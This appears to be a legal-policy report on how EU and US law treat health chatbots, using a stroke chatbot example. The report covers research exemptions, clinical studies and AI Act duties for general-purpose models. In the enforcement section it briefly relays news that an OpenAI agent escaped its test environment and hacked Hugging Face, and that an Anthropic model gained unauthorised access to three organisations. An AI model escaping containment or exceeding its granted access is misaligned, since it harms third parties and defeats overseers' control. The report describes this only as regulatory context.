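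### When a general chatbot gives device-like advice

A maker can try to keep a chatbot in the consumer category by instructing its model not to act as a medical device. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether such instructions work. They gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 the role of a decision-support tool in a doctor's office. They told the models that the FDA had not authorised them, so they should support the professional's judgement without giving specific directives, especially in emergencies.

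The researchers first asked about preventive care, then described an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, acute stroke or opioid overdose. Finally, they added a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They repeated each sequence five times per model, then ran the experiment again with 48 examples from the FDA's 2022 guidance in the instructions.

| Request | GPT-4, device-like answers | Llama-3, device-like answers |
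|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% in final answers |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Desperate intern, short instructions | 80% | 36% |
| Desperate intern, with 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

The examples did not change the overall emergency rates. Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with some of the answers they list. For instance, Llama-3 suggested aspirin for an acute stroke, but aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding, and a doctor's office normally has no scanner to check for bleeding.

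The legal test for a device is what the maker intends, so these answers do not make GPT-4 or Llama-3 a device. But they show that a maker could not rely on written instructions alone to keep those models within a non-medical purpose. Restricting them completely may also be undesirable, because a chatbot is no safer if it refuses to tell a bystander to call an ambulance.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on 2026 models. The nearest newer evidence is from Fraile Navarro and colleagues, who asked six models in ordinary language how soon a patient needed care. The models gave advice, but they had no instruction to hold back, so the results cannot show whether newer models follow such instructions better.

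Many makers of health chatbots do not try to avoid a medical purpose. In September 2024, Chu, Modi and colleagues searched OpenAI's GPT store, where anyone can publish a customised version of ChatGPT. *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep* (2025) reports the results for 1,055 customised chatbots, and is the survey that Marsfeldt and colleagues cite. More than half of the chatbots (587) concerned psychology, and 927 addressed patients, alone or together with professionals. One chatbot, "Therapist • Psychologist (non-medical therapy)", accounted for about 55% of more than 360,000 conversations.

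Chu and colleagues acknowledge that not all of these unapproved chatbots needed authorisation. But the description of "AI Cardiologist" listed "heart disease detection, diagnosis, and patient support", which is plainly a medical purpose. Such a product is in the consumer category only because no regulator has removed it. The researchers also questioned the ten most popular chatbots about themselves. Seven gave answers arguing that they needed no approval, and none could cite research showing that it was safe. These answers are generated text, so they are weak evidence of what the makers knew, but a worried user would have read them.

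### Cheap access and unreviewed risk

The case for leaving these products alone is that many users would otherwise get no help. The FDA's committee accepted that AI therapy could shorten waits and reach more people. At the same meeting, Caroline Pearson, whose institute evaluates digital health products, said digital mental-health tools show the greatest benefit for people who receive no other care. Regulation would also add costs. The annual fee for registering a device maker is $11,423, according to Reason. That is a small sum for OpenAI, but a start-up would also have to pay for trials, which cost far more.

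Access to a chatbot helps people only if its advice leaves them better off than what they would otherwise have done. The randomised study suggests that the older models' advice did not, since people with a search engine did just as well. The risk varies with the medical problem. A poor explanation of cholesterol does little damage, whereas reassuring someone who is having a pulmonary embolism can kill them. Committee members also worried that poorer patients would get chatbots while others saw clinicians.

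Letting companies sell general health information without review seems reasonable, but much less so once a product tells individuals whether their symptoms can wait. A trial with around 1,300 volunteers and written scenarios puts no patient at risk, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could easily afford it. Consumer law gives such a company some reasons to run one, mainly the fear of lawsuits, but does not require it.

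### What the stroke chatbot would have to show

To sell the stroke chatbot as consumer software, its maker would first have to change what it offers. It could not give the chatbot to patients through a hospital to guide their recovery, or send their questionnaires to their doctors. In the EU it would probably have to drop stroke patients as the target group. What remained would be a well-being app for the general public, with these duties:

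| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What must the maker show? | Support for any health claim it advertises | That users know they are dealing with an AI, and an analysis of the product's risks if general product safety law covers the app |
| By what kind of study? | Usually a randomised trial for a claimed health benefit, otherwise none | None prescribed |
| To whom? | The FTC if it investigates, or a court if someone sues | A market surveillance authority or a court, on request |
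| Before or after sale? | The maker needs support before it advertises, but outsiders normally see it later | The maker analyses risks before sale, and authorities usually check afterwards |
| What triggers renewal? | A new health claim | A change that makes the risk analysis out of date |

In the EU, the maker would also need a legal basis for handling health data, and Marsfeldt and colleagues consider explicit consent the most reliable one. Consent protects the user's privacy but doesn't affect whether the advice is correct.

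Stroke survivors could still download the app and ask it about blood thinners. A careful maker would test how the app answers them and whether it recognises a second stroke when the user plays down the symptoms. But the maker could launch the app in either market without these tests, as long as it made no claims about these abilities.

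## Exemptions for research and testing

A developer that tests its chatbot on stroke patients before launch needs permission to use a product it has not yet shown to be safe. Product law has to allow such testing, because otherwise nobody could collect clinical evidence. But "research" can mean four different things in law, and an exemption for one does not cover the others.

| Activity | Example | Relief | What ends it |
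|---|---|---|---|
| A system built only for science | A university builds a chatbot to study how people with speech loss phrase questions | The AI Act does not apply | Any use outside research |
| Development before sale | A start-up tests a prototype on invented conversations | The AI Act does not apply | Launch, or testing in real-world conditions |
| A supervised study on people | A hospital recruits discharged patients to try the prototype | Patients may use a device that nobody may yet sell | The end of the study |
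| A tool a hospital makes for its own use | A hospital builds a chatbot and runs it itself | In the EU, no notified body | Transfer to another organisation, or an equivalent product on the market |

### The AI Act's two exemptions

Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 reform changed neither provision. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a hospital that adopts its own prototype for routine care loses the Article 2(8) exemption even if it never sells the software.

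The words "sole purpose" in Article 2(6) are the hardest to apply. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) reads them as a condition on both how a system was developed and how people use it. A university is therefore exempt if it builds software to analyse cancer images and uses it only in the laboratory, but not if it buys a company's diagnostic software and uses it only for research, because the company built that software to diagnose patients. It is unclear whether the exemption applies if developers set out to build a melanoma detector for patients and then decide to use it only for research. On a literal reading it does not, which Meszaros and colleagues consider illogical.

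Losing this exemption often adds fewer duties than it seems to. The university that bought the diagnostic software becomes a deployer, but the company already has most of the duties. Keeping the exemption removes only the AI Act's requirements, so device law and data protection law still apply. If a university builds its stroke chatbot on a commercial general-purpose model, the chatbot may be exempt, but the model is not, because its provider did not develop it solely for science.

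The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act never defines real-world conditions. Hospitals often try out AI in silent mode, in which the software processes live patient data but clinicians don't see its output. Meszaros and colleagues think that whether this counts as real-world testing depends on what the hospital is testing. If diagnostic software silently diagnoses real patients, the hospital is testing it for its intended purpose and may need approval and consent. If engineers only check that data arrive intact, they are probably still in the development phase.

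A chatbot for patients can't really run in silent mode. Its developer could give it questions patients had asked nurses and keep its answers hidden, but this has the same limit as testing on old conversations.

Meszaros and colleagues also describe hypothetical ways a company might abuse the exemptions. It could split a diagnostic product into three models, submit one for real-world testing and keep the other two officially "in the lab" while they benefit from the same data. It could also feed live patient data into a supposed simulation. They consider most such schemes likely to break the law. They are equally concerned about honest researchers, because public funders often require universities to work with companies, and a strict reading of "sole purpose" could deny those projects an exemption meant for them.

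In the explanatory memorandum to its 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal, the European Commission reported that stakeholders needed guidance on both exemptions, including for the development of medical devices, and promised to work on this "with priority". In January 2026, Interoperable Europe, an EU portal for digital public services, still listed the research exemptions among the subjects stakeholders wanted clarified. No such guidance appears to have been published by early December 2026.

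### Real-world testing and sandboxes

Article 60 of the AI Act sets the conditions for testing a high-risk system on real people before launch. It originally covered uses such as screening job applicants. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 extended it to AI in products such as medical devices.

The provider writes a testing plan and sends it to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. Participants must give informed consent, and they can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the provider to delete their data. The test may last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Qualified staff must oversee it, and the provider must report serious incidents and pay for any damage for which it is liable.

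The provider must also ensure that people can effectively reverse or disregard the system's output. This is easier for software that ranks job applications, since a recruiter can review the applications again, than for a chatbot that discusses blood thinners, since a patient who has skipped several doses on its advice may already have had another stroke. The provider could have a nurse approve any reply that might change a patient's treatment, but it would then be testing the chatbot and the nurse together.

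The extension leaves intact other EU and national rules on testing products such as medical software, according to recital 26, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. A company that tests a medical chatbot on patients must therefore still follow the MDR's rules for clinical studies. The European Commission has not yet settled how the AI Act's testing plan fits with the study plan that the MDR requires.

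Developers can also apply to a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which an authority supervises testing for a limited time. Every EU country must have access to one by 2 August 2027, a year later than legislators planned. A developer that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act, but it remains liable to anyone it injures. The developer receives an exit report on what it did and learned, which notified bodies must take "positively into account". The report may speed up their assessment, but it does not replace clinical evidence.

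### Studies and hospital-made devices under the MDR

Under the MDR, a study of a device's safety or performance in people is a clinical investigation. The sponsor, the organisation responsible for the study, applies to the national authority with a study plan and earlier test results, and an ethics committee reviews the study. The device must already meet the MDR's general safety requirements except for the aspects under investigation, for which the sponsor must take every precaution. A research device therefore needs some product evidence before the first patient uses it.

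The depth of the authority's review depends on the device's class. For Class I devices and non-invasive Class IIa or IIb devices, which include stand-alone software, the sponsor may generally start once the authority confirms that the application is complete, unless the ethics committee has objected. For Class III software, the sponsor must wait for authorisation. National law can impose stricter requirements.

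These rules apply in full when a company wants the results for its own market approval. Academic studies without that aim must meet fewer EU requirements, plus each country's own. Working under ethics approval alone is convenient for researchers, but Marsfeldt and colleagues warn that they may run an expensive field trial and later find that the features they tested put the chatbot under stricter rules than they planned for. They would then have to redesign it, and the trial would have tested a different version from the one on sale.

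Registry research with the stroke chatbot's questionnaires would not involve a medical device, so it falls outside the MDR. Marsfeldt and colleagues think this holds even when the data identify individual patients. They also think it might be acceptable for researchers to leave out questions about suicide, though a hospital probably could not leave them out of a chatbot it recommends for care.

The exemption for hospital-made devices, in Article 5(5) of the MDR, allows use in routine care. A health institution may make a device and use it on its own patients without a notified body or the CE mark that products on the EU market carry. The device must still meet the general safety requirements, and the institution must work under a quality management system, publish a declaration about the device and review experience from its use. The institution may not transfer the device to another legal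 entity or produce it on an industrial scale. It must also justify in writing that no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance.

Under that last condition, a competitor's product can end a hospital's exemption. Marsfeldt and colleagues report that no chatbot that collects patients' own assessments of their recovery has yet obtained MDR certification, so a hospital could currently argue that the market offers nothing equivalent. That argument would weaken once a company had one certified. It is also doubtful whether patients who use a chatbot at home are using it "within" a health institution, as Article 5(5) requires.

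The AI Act has no matching exemption for hospitals. But because an in-house device needs no third-party assessment, the hospital would probably avoid the Act's high-risk requirements as well.

### Investigational devices in the United States

In the United States, the FDA's investigational device regulations allow researchers to use an unauthorised device in a study. How much review the study needs depends on whether the device poses a significant risk, meaning that it could seriously endanger participants. Such devices can include implants, life-supporting devices and products of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease.

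For a significant-risk device, the sponsor needs approval from the FDA and from an institutional review board, the American equivalent of an ethics committee. The study can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. For other devices, the board's approval is enough, and the sponsor follows a shorter set of rules on consent, labelling, monitoring and records. The sponsor judges the risk first, the board can disagree, and the FDA makes the final decision. A chatbot that tells patients whether to take a missed dose of a blood thinner would probably pose a significant risk, while one that only reminds them to fill in questionnaires probably would not.

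The sponsor may not promote the device as safe or effective, charge more than it needs to recover its costs, or prolong the study beyond what the research requires. These limits prevent a company from selling a device commercially by calling the sales a trial.

The label "For Research Use Only" protects developers much less than many of them assume. FDA rules provide it, along with the words "Not for use in diagnostic procedures", for laboratory test products in an early phase of research. It has no special legal effect on a chatbot. Even for laboratory products, the FDA looks at how the seller markets and supports them, much as courts did with the online seller who offered prescription drug ingredients "for research only".

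US ethics rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A hospital that only wants to improve its own service can often conclude that its project is "quality improvement", not research, and needs neither a review board nor consent. But if the hospital is testing the safety or effectiveness of software that is an unauthorised device, the FDA's rules apply regardless of the label.

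### The ruling on laboratory-developed tests

The United States has no counterpart to Article 5(5), but a 2025 court decision gave hospitals an argument for one. Many laboratories design tests that only they perform. For decades the FDA maintained that these tests were devices but mostly chose not to enforce the device rules against them. In May 2024 it issued a regulation to phase in enforcement over four years, reasoning that a laboratory that designs a test is a manufacturer like any other.

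Laboratory associations sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the whole regulation in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA*. The judge held that a device is a physical article, whereas a laboratory-developed test is a professional service that trained staff perform with such articles. Under this reading, a company that sells a test kit makes a device, but a laboratory that develops its own procedure and reports the result to a doctor does not. Congress had also already put laboratories under a separate statute. The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the old wording of its rules.

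A hospital could try to extend this reasoning to AI by arguing that staff who build a model and use it on the hospital's own patients are practising medicine, not manufacturing. Device law already has a small exception of this kind. Licensed practitioners who make devices solely for use in their own practice need not register as manufacturers, and the 510(k) requirement applies only to those who must register.

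The analogy is weak for two reasons. Laboratories remain subject to federal inspection and quality rules under their own statute, while no similar regime covers software written by hospitals. Congress also plainly assumed that software can be a device, even though it is hardly a physical article, or it would not have needed to exclude some software functions in 2016. The argument is weaker still for the stroke chatbot, because patients use it at home with no professional to check the output before they see it.

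### What consent and ethics approval can establish

In all these studies, three safeguards take the place of full product evidence. The protocol fixes what the researchers will do, whom they will recruit and when they will stop. An independent committee judges whether the risks are reasonable given the possible benefits and the knowledge to be gained. Participants then decide whether to accept those risks.

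These exemptions do not require the product to work. An ethics committee can approve a study because nobody knows whether a chatbot helps, and a well-run trial that finds no benefit has still succeeded as research. The committee also decides before there are any results, so "ethically approved" on a company's website means that the study was acceptable to conduct, regardless of what it found.

A small study can miss a substantial risk of serious harm. Suppose 40 patients use the chatbot for three months and none is seriously harmed. If the true risk of serious harm were 7%, a group of 40 would still have no cases about one time in twenty, so the pilot cannot rule out a risk of that size. With 1,000 patients and no serious harm, the same calculation gives an upper limit on the risk of about 0.3%.

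The safeguards can also make the chatbot look better than it is, as staff monitoring may have done in the Therabot trial. Researchers may exclude patients with severe speech problems, who are harder to recruit and more likely to misunderstand an answer.

### Two tests that outgrew their labels

In January 2023 Rob Morris, co-founder of the online peer-support service Koko, announced that about 4,000 people had received mental-health support written with the help of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Volunteers could edit the model's drafts or send them unchanged. Morris described this as an experiment. When critics asked about ethics review, he replied that the experiment was exempt from the consent rules and that users had opted in.

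Morris may have been right about the law. US rules on human research mostly bind federally funded institutions and studies of products that the FDA regulates, and a private peer-support service can fall outside both groups. Koko chose to withdraw the feature after a few days because simulated empathy felt "weird, empty" to Morris, although users had rated the AI-assisted messages more highly. No regulator is known to have ruled on the exemption.

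A British hospital trust had less freedom to use patient records for testing. In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS trust began giving Google's DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that used a fixed NHS formula, not machine learning, to warn clinicians of acute kidney injury. The trust treated the transfer as part of patients' direct care, for which it could assume their consent. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, who enforces UK data protection law, found that the trust had broken the law because patients would not have expected their records to be used to test an app.

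The trust was allowed to keep using Streams, which DeepMind had meanwhile registered as a Class I device. Neither the commissioner's investigation nor the registration required proof that the app improved patients' health. Connell and colleagues evaluated the app in 2019 and found no clear improvement in kidney recovery.

### What the stroke chatbot would have to show

Suppose that a hospital and a start-up want to give the chatbot to 200 patients after discharge, and that it will answer questions about their medication. This is a study of a medical device on people, so neither of the AI Act's research exemptions is enough. They would need to show the following:

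| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What must they show? | Risks that are reasonable in view of the expected benefits and knowledge | The same, and that the chatbot meets the general safety requirements apart from the aspects under test |
| By what kind of study? | Software tests and other work without patients, plus a protocol for the trial itself | The same |
| To whom? | A review board, and the FDA if the risk is significant | An ethics committee and the national authority |
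| Before or after use? | Before the first patient takes part, then reports of serious problems | The same, plus a final report, normally within a year of the end of the study |
| What triggers renewal? | A significant change to the chatbot or protocol, and the board's review at least once a year | A substantial change to the study |

The partners should keep the underlying model fixed during the trial and record its version, because a regulator will later ask whether the chatbot in the study is the one on sale. They should also decide in advance whether the chatbot will stay in use after the study, since patients who have come to rely on it may want to keep it and the hospital may see no reason to switch it off. If it stays in use, it becomes an ordinary medical device in routine use, and the start-up needs the full device evidence for its class unless the hospital itself made the chatbot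 and can meet the conditions of Article 5(5).

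## The general-purpose model pathway

EU law requires the company that trained the model inside a stroke chatbot to document that model. If the model is among the most advanced, the company must also test for dangers such as helping someone make biological weapons. No regulator has to approve the model before release, and neither the documentation nor the tests have to concern stroke patients.

### What makes a model general-purpose

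The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but this definition sets no measurable threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore supply a rough numerical test. A model normally qualifies if its training compute, the number of floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) used to train it, exceeds 10²³ and it can generate text or speech, or turn text prompts into images or video. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

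The compute threshold has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech exceeds it but is not general-purpose, because it does one job. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it handles many tasks well. Nearly any commercial model that a start-up would choose for a stroke chatbot is general-purpose. Adapting the model does not normally make the start-up a model provider, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* limits that status to modifications that use more than a third of the original training compute.

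### When the Act presumes systemic risk

Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the AI Act, a systemic risk is one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. Such a risk may arise from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to, for example, public health or security. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations.

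The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so the notice may be due before training starts.

A provider can use the notice to argue that its model is an exception. The provider must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Safeguards do not help its case, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. The stricter duties apply while the Commission considers the argument and end if it agrees.

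The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the number of users, so a modest model could qualify if many businesses relied on it. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

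### A worked compute estimate

For most language models, engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

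Suppose the stroke chatbot runs on a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is 63 times the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, but 63% of the threshold for systemic risk. If the developer had trained the same model on 24 trillion tokens, the total would have been just over 10²⁵.

The provider also has to count later fine-tuning and the compute it used to generate private training text, including discarded text. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. The formula suits "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. For designs that use only part of the network at a time, engineers usually count only the active parameters.

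A provider can instead multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. In one of the Commission's examples, chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second run for 200,000 chip-hours at half that speed, which comes to about 10²³ operations.

### What providers must produce

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises these duties.

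| Applies to | What the provider must produce | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| All general-purpose models | Technical documentation on the model's design, training, testing, data, compute and energy use | The AI Office, on request |
| | Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies |
| | A copyright policy and a summary of the training content | The public, in the case of the summary |
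| Models with systemic risk | Evaluations, including adversarial tests in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour | The AI Office |
| | An assessment of systemic risks and measures to reduce them | The AI Office |
| | Reports of serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| | Adequate security for the model and the computers it runs on | The AI Office, which can check it |

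Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the model's parameters are public and the model poses no systemic risk.

Most large developers meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. Under that chapter, a developer writes a framework for assessing and limiting systemic risks and sends the AI Office a report on each model before release. The developer largely decides for itself how much risk is acceptable but must justify the decision.

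The Code is voluntary. When the Code launched, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A provider can comply in another way if it persuades the Commission that its method is adequate. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

The duty to report incidents can apply even when only one patient is harmed. The AI Office's definition of an incident includes any malfunction of a model that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health. If a chatbot built on a model with systemic risk gave wrong advice about blood thinners and a stroke patient died, the model's provider might have to report the death, within ten days under the Code. But the provider would first have to learn of the death from the hospital or the chatbot's maker.

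### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, require corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that it could even recall models "in extreme cases".

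The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to Mills (2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*), and covered safety, security and copyright. No fine or recall appears to have followed by early December.

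Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, while an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office found both companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked them for information.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the escape of an unreleased model. The Act's definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before release, which helps the developer in such a case. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run and require providers of systemic-risk models to manage risks from then on. If the Act were read to exclude unreleased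 models, the AI Office would lose much of its authority over accidents during testing.

The unit that evaluates models also has limited capacity. It had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), although a panel of 60 outside scientists supports it.

The AI Office also supervises some finished products. Since the 2026 reform, it alone supervises systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the underlying model's developer. It would therefore supervise a model company's own well-being chatbot, while a national authority would supervise a start-up's chatbot built on the same model. The reform makes exceptions for sectors with their own supervision, which probably include medical devices.

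### California, New York and other jurisdictions

No US federal law imposes comparable duties on model developers, but two states have passed laws on "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced general-purpose ones. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

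| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | The same |
| Developers with the main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Central duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office within the state's financial regulator |
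| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example was trained with about 6% of the compute needed to reach the higher threshold, so its developer would have no duties under either law.

Such rules are still proposals in Congress. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 that would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

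California's law covers catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in certain ways, such as the model helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison which found that these categories have no direct counterpart in the EU, and that related incidents below the threshold are not added together. A model that harmed 200 stroke patients, each at home and on a different day, would be unlikely to count under California's law, whereas one death can meet the EU's definition of a serious incident.

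Schwab and colleagues studied AI rules in the EU and in jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models, including the UK, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. They searched legal texts for four kinds of provision: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had at least three of the four kinds, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of them required model developers to evaluate their models. The study is a working paper and counts minor and major provisions equally, so its percentages are a rough guide to how strict each regime is.

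These countries usually impose any duties on companies that use or supply finished products. This leaves a gap for biological misuse, because a developer determines much of what a model can do before anyone builds a product on it. It is less of a problem for medical advice, where the finished product is what can harm the patient.

### Why model evidence says little about patients

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the large-scale harms that providers must address include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

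Tests for biological misuse measure whether a model gives an attacker meaningful help, so a refusal is often a good result. But a refusal may harm a stroke patient who has missed a dose of a blood thinner and needs a correct answer. A model can do well on misuse tests and badly on tests of medical advice, or the reverse.

The Act does not clearly require a provider to study medical errors, though a provider may choose to. Poor medical advice is arguably a systemic risk, because the legal definition mentions public health and hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots about their symptoms. But the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, and weaker models give bad advice too.

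Even a good medical test of the model would leave much unknown. Wang and colleagues call it a "framing trap" to evaluate a model apart from the people and institutions that will use it. They add that fine-tuning and instructions can make the same model behave quite differently on seemingly identical tasks. The experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues fits this argument, because changing the format altered how often the models underestimated the urgency of emergencies, though only in four scenarios.

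Some evidence about the model is still useful to the chatbot's maker. Scores on medical questions can help the maker choose between models, and tests for manipulation matter for patients who are lonely or confused. None of this evidence measures how often the finished chatbot gives dangerous advice.

### What the chatbot's maker receives and what it must test

Under the AI Act, a model provider must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. The Commission's list of required information leaves most questions about patients for the chatbot's maker to answer.

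| Subject | What the model provider supplies | What the chatbot's maker must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable uses | Intended tasks and an acceptable-use policy | Whether the policy allows medical advice and the model is good enough at it |
| Training data | Its type, origin and selection | Whether answers agree with current stroke guidelines in the patient's country |
| Integration | The model's design, input and output formats, and the tools it needs | How the model behaves with the chatbot's own instructions and medical documents in a long conversation |
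| Errors | No medical error rate | How often the chatbot gives wrong advice about medication or misses a second stroke |
| Patients | No evidence from patients | Whether people with impaired speech or memory understand the answers and act on them |

If the provider withholds the required information, the maker can complain to the AI Office through a dedicated channel. A maker that chooses an exempt open-source model may receive less documentation, but it can keep its own copy of the model and prevent unexpected changes during a clinical trial.

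An American maker may also receive less documentation. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that developers can easily give full documentation to European customers and the legal minimum to everyone else, because the model is the same and only the paperwork differs. California requires large developers to publish, with each new frontier model, a report on its intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, which helps somewhat. The FDA has also proposed a "model master file" for information about underlying models.

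When a patient is harmed, it may be hard to establish which company is responsible. Wang and colleagues explain that, under a US rule for component parts, a supplier is generally liable only if the part itself was defective, if building it into the product made it defective, or if the supplier was substantially involved in that work. This assumes that a court can still tell the part from the product. A wrong answer about a missed dose could come from the model's training, the start-up's instructions or an outdated document in its library, and the court might need expert evidence on all three. A maker that kept its own test results could more easily show where the fault lay.

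### Compute as a measure of risk

In its guidelines, the Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and two of its examples illustrate this. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² operations to train, which is below the general-purpose threshold. Another with only 600 million parameters is above the threshold, at 1.3 × 10²³, because its developer used eleven times as much text. The guidelines do not name the models, but the figures match Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B. Phi-3-mini does better on standard tests of knowledge, despite using less training compute.

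A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the large model, so the small one may be nearly as capable while staying well below 10²⁵.

Wang and colleagues object that compute thresholds miss harmful systems that need little compute, such as misinformation bots, and catch harmless ones, such as climate models. The complaint about harmless systems does not apply to the EU's test, which excludes weather models that cannot generate language. Their broader objection is harder to answer. They argue that the uses of a general-purpose model have so little in common that rules for the model itself tend to rely on technical properties like size, which are poor indicators of any particular harm.

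Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure, but say it only has to select models for closer examination. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute suits this purpose because it is easy to measure, can be known before training and generally rises with capability. They advised against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. The EU rules largely follow this approach, since a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate smaller models. Benchmarks would measure capability more directly, but nobody can run them before the model is trained.

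Wang and colleagues accept technical thresholds as a last resort, when rules about use are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Help with biological weapons arguably meets these conditions, because acting after an attack would be too late. Unsafe advice to stroke patients does not, because regulators can examine the chatbot itself. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers should look for catastrophic risks, but a hospital should not treat whether a model is above or below a threshold as evidence about its patients' safety.

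### What the stroke chatbot's model provider would have to show

The model provider's duties depend on the model's size and, in the United States, on the provider's revenue.

| Question | EU, any general-purpose model | EU, additional duties for systemic risk | California and New York, large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the provider show? | How it built the model, what the model can do and how it respects copyright | That it has assessed and reduced large-scale risks and secured the model | How it manages catastrophic risks |
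| By what kind of study? | None prescribed, but it must document its tests | Model evaluations, including adversarial tests | Assessments described in its own framework |
| To whom? | The AI Office on request, and companies that build on the model | The AI Office | The public and state authorities |
| Before or after sale? | Documents before release, checks afterwards | Notice as early as the planning of training, then continuous assessment | Publication, without prior approval |
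| What triggers renewal? | A change that makes the documents out of date | New risks or important decisions about the model | A new or substantially changed frontier model, and a yearly review of the framework |

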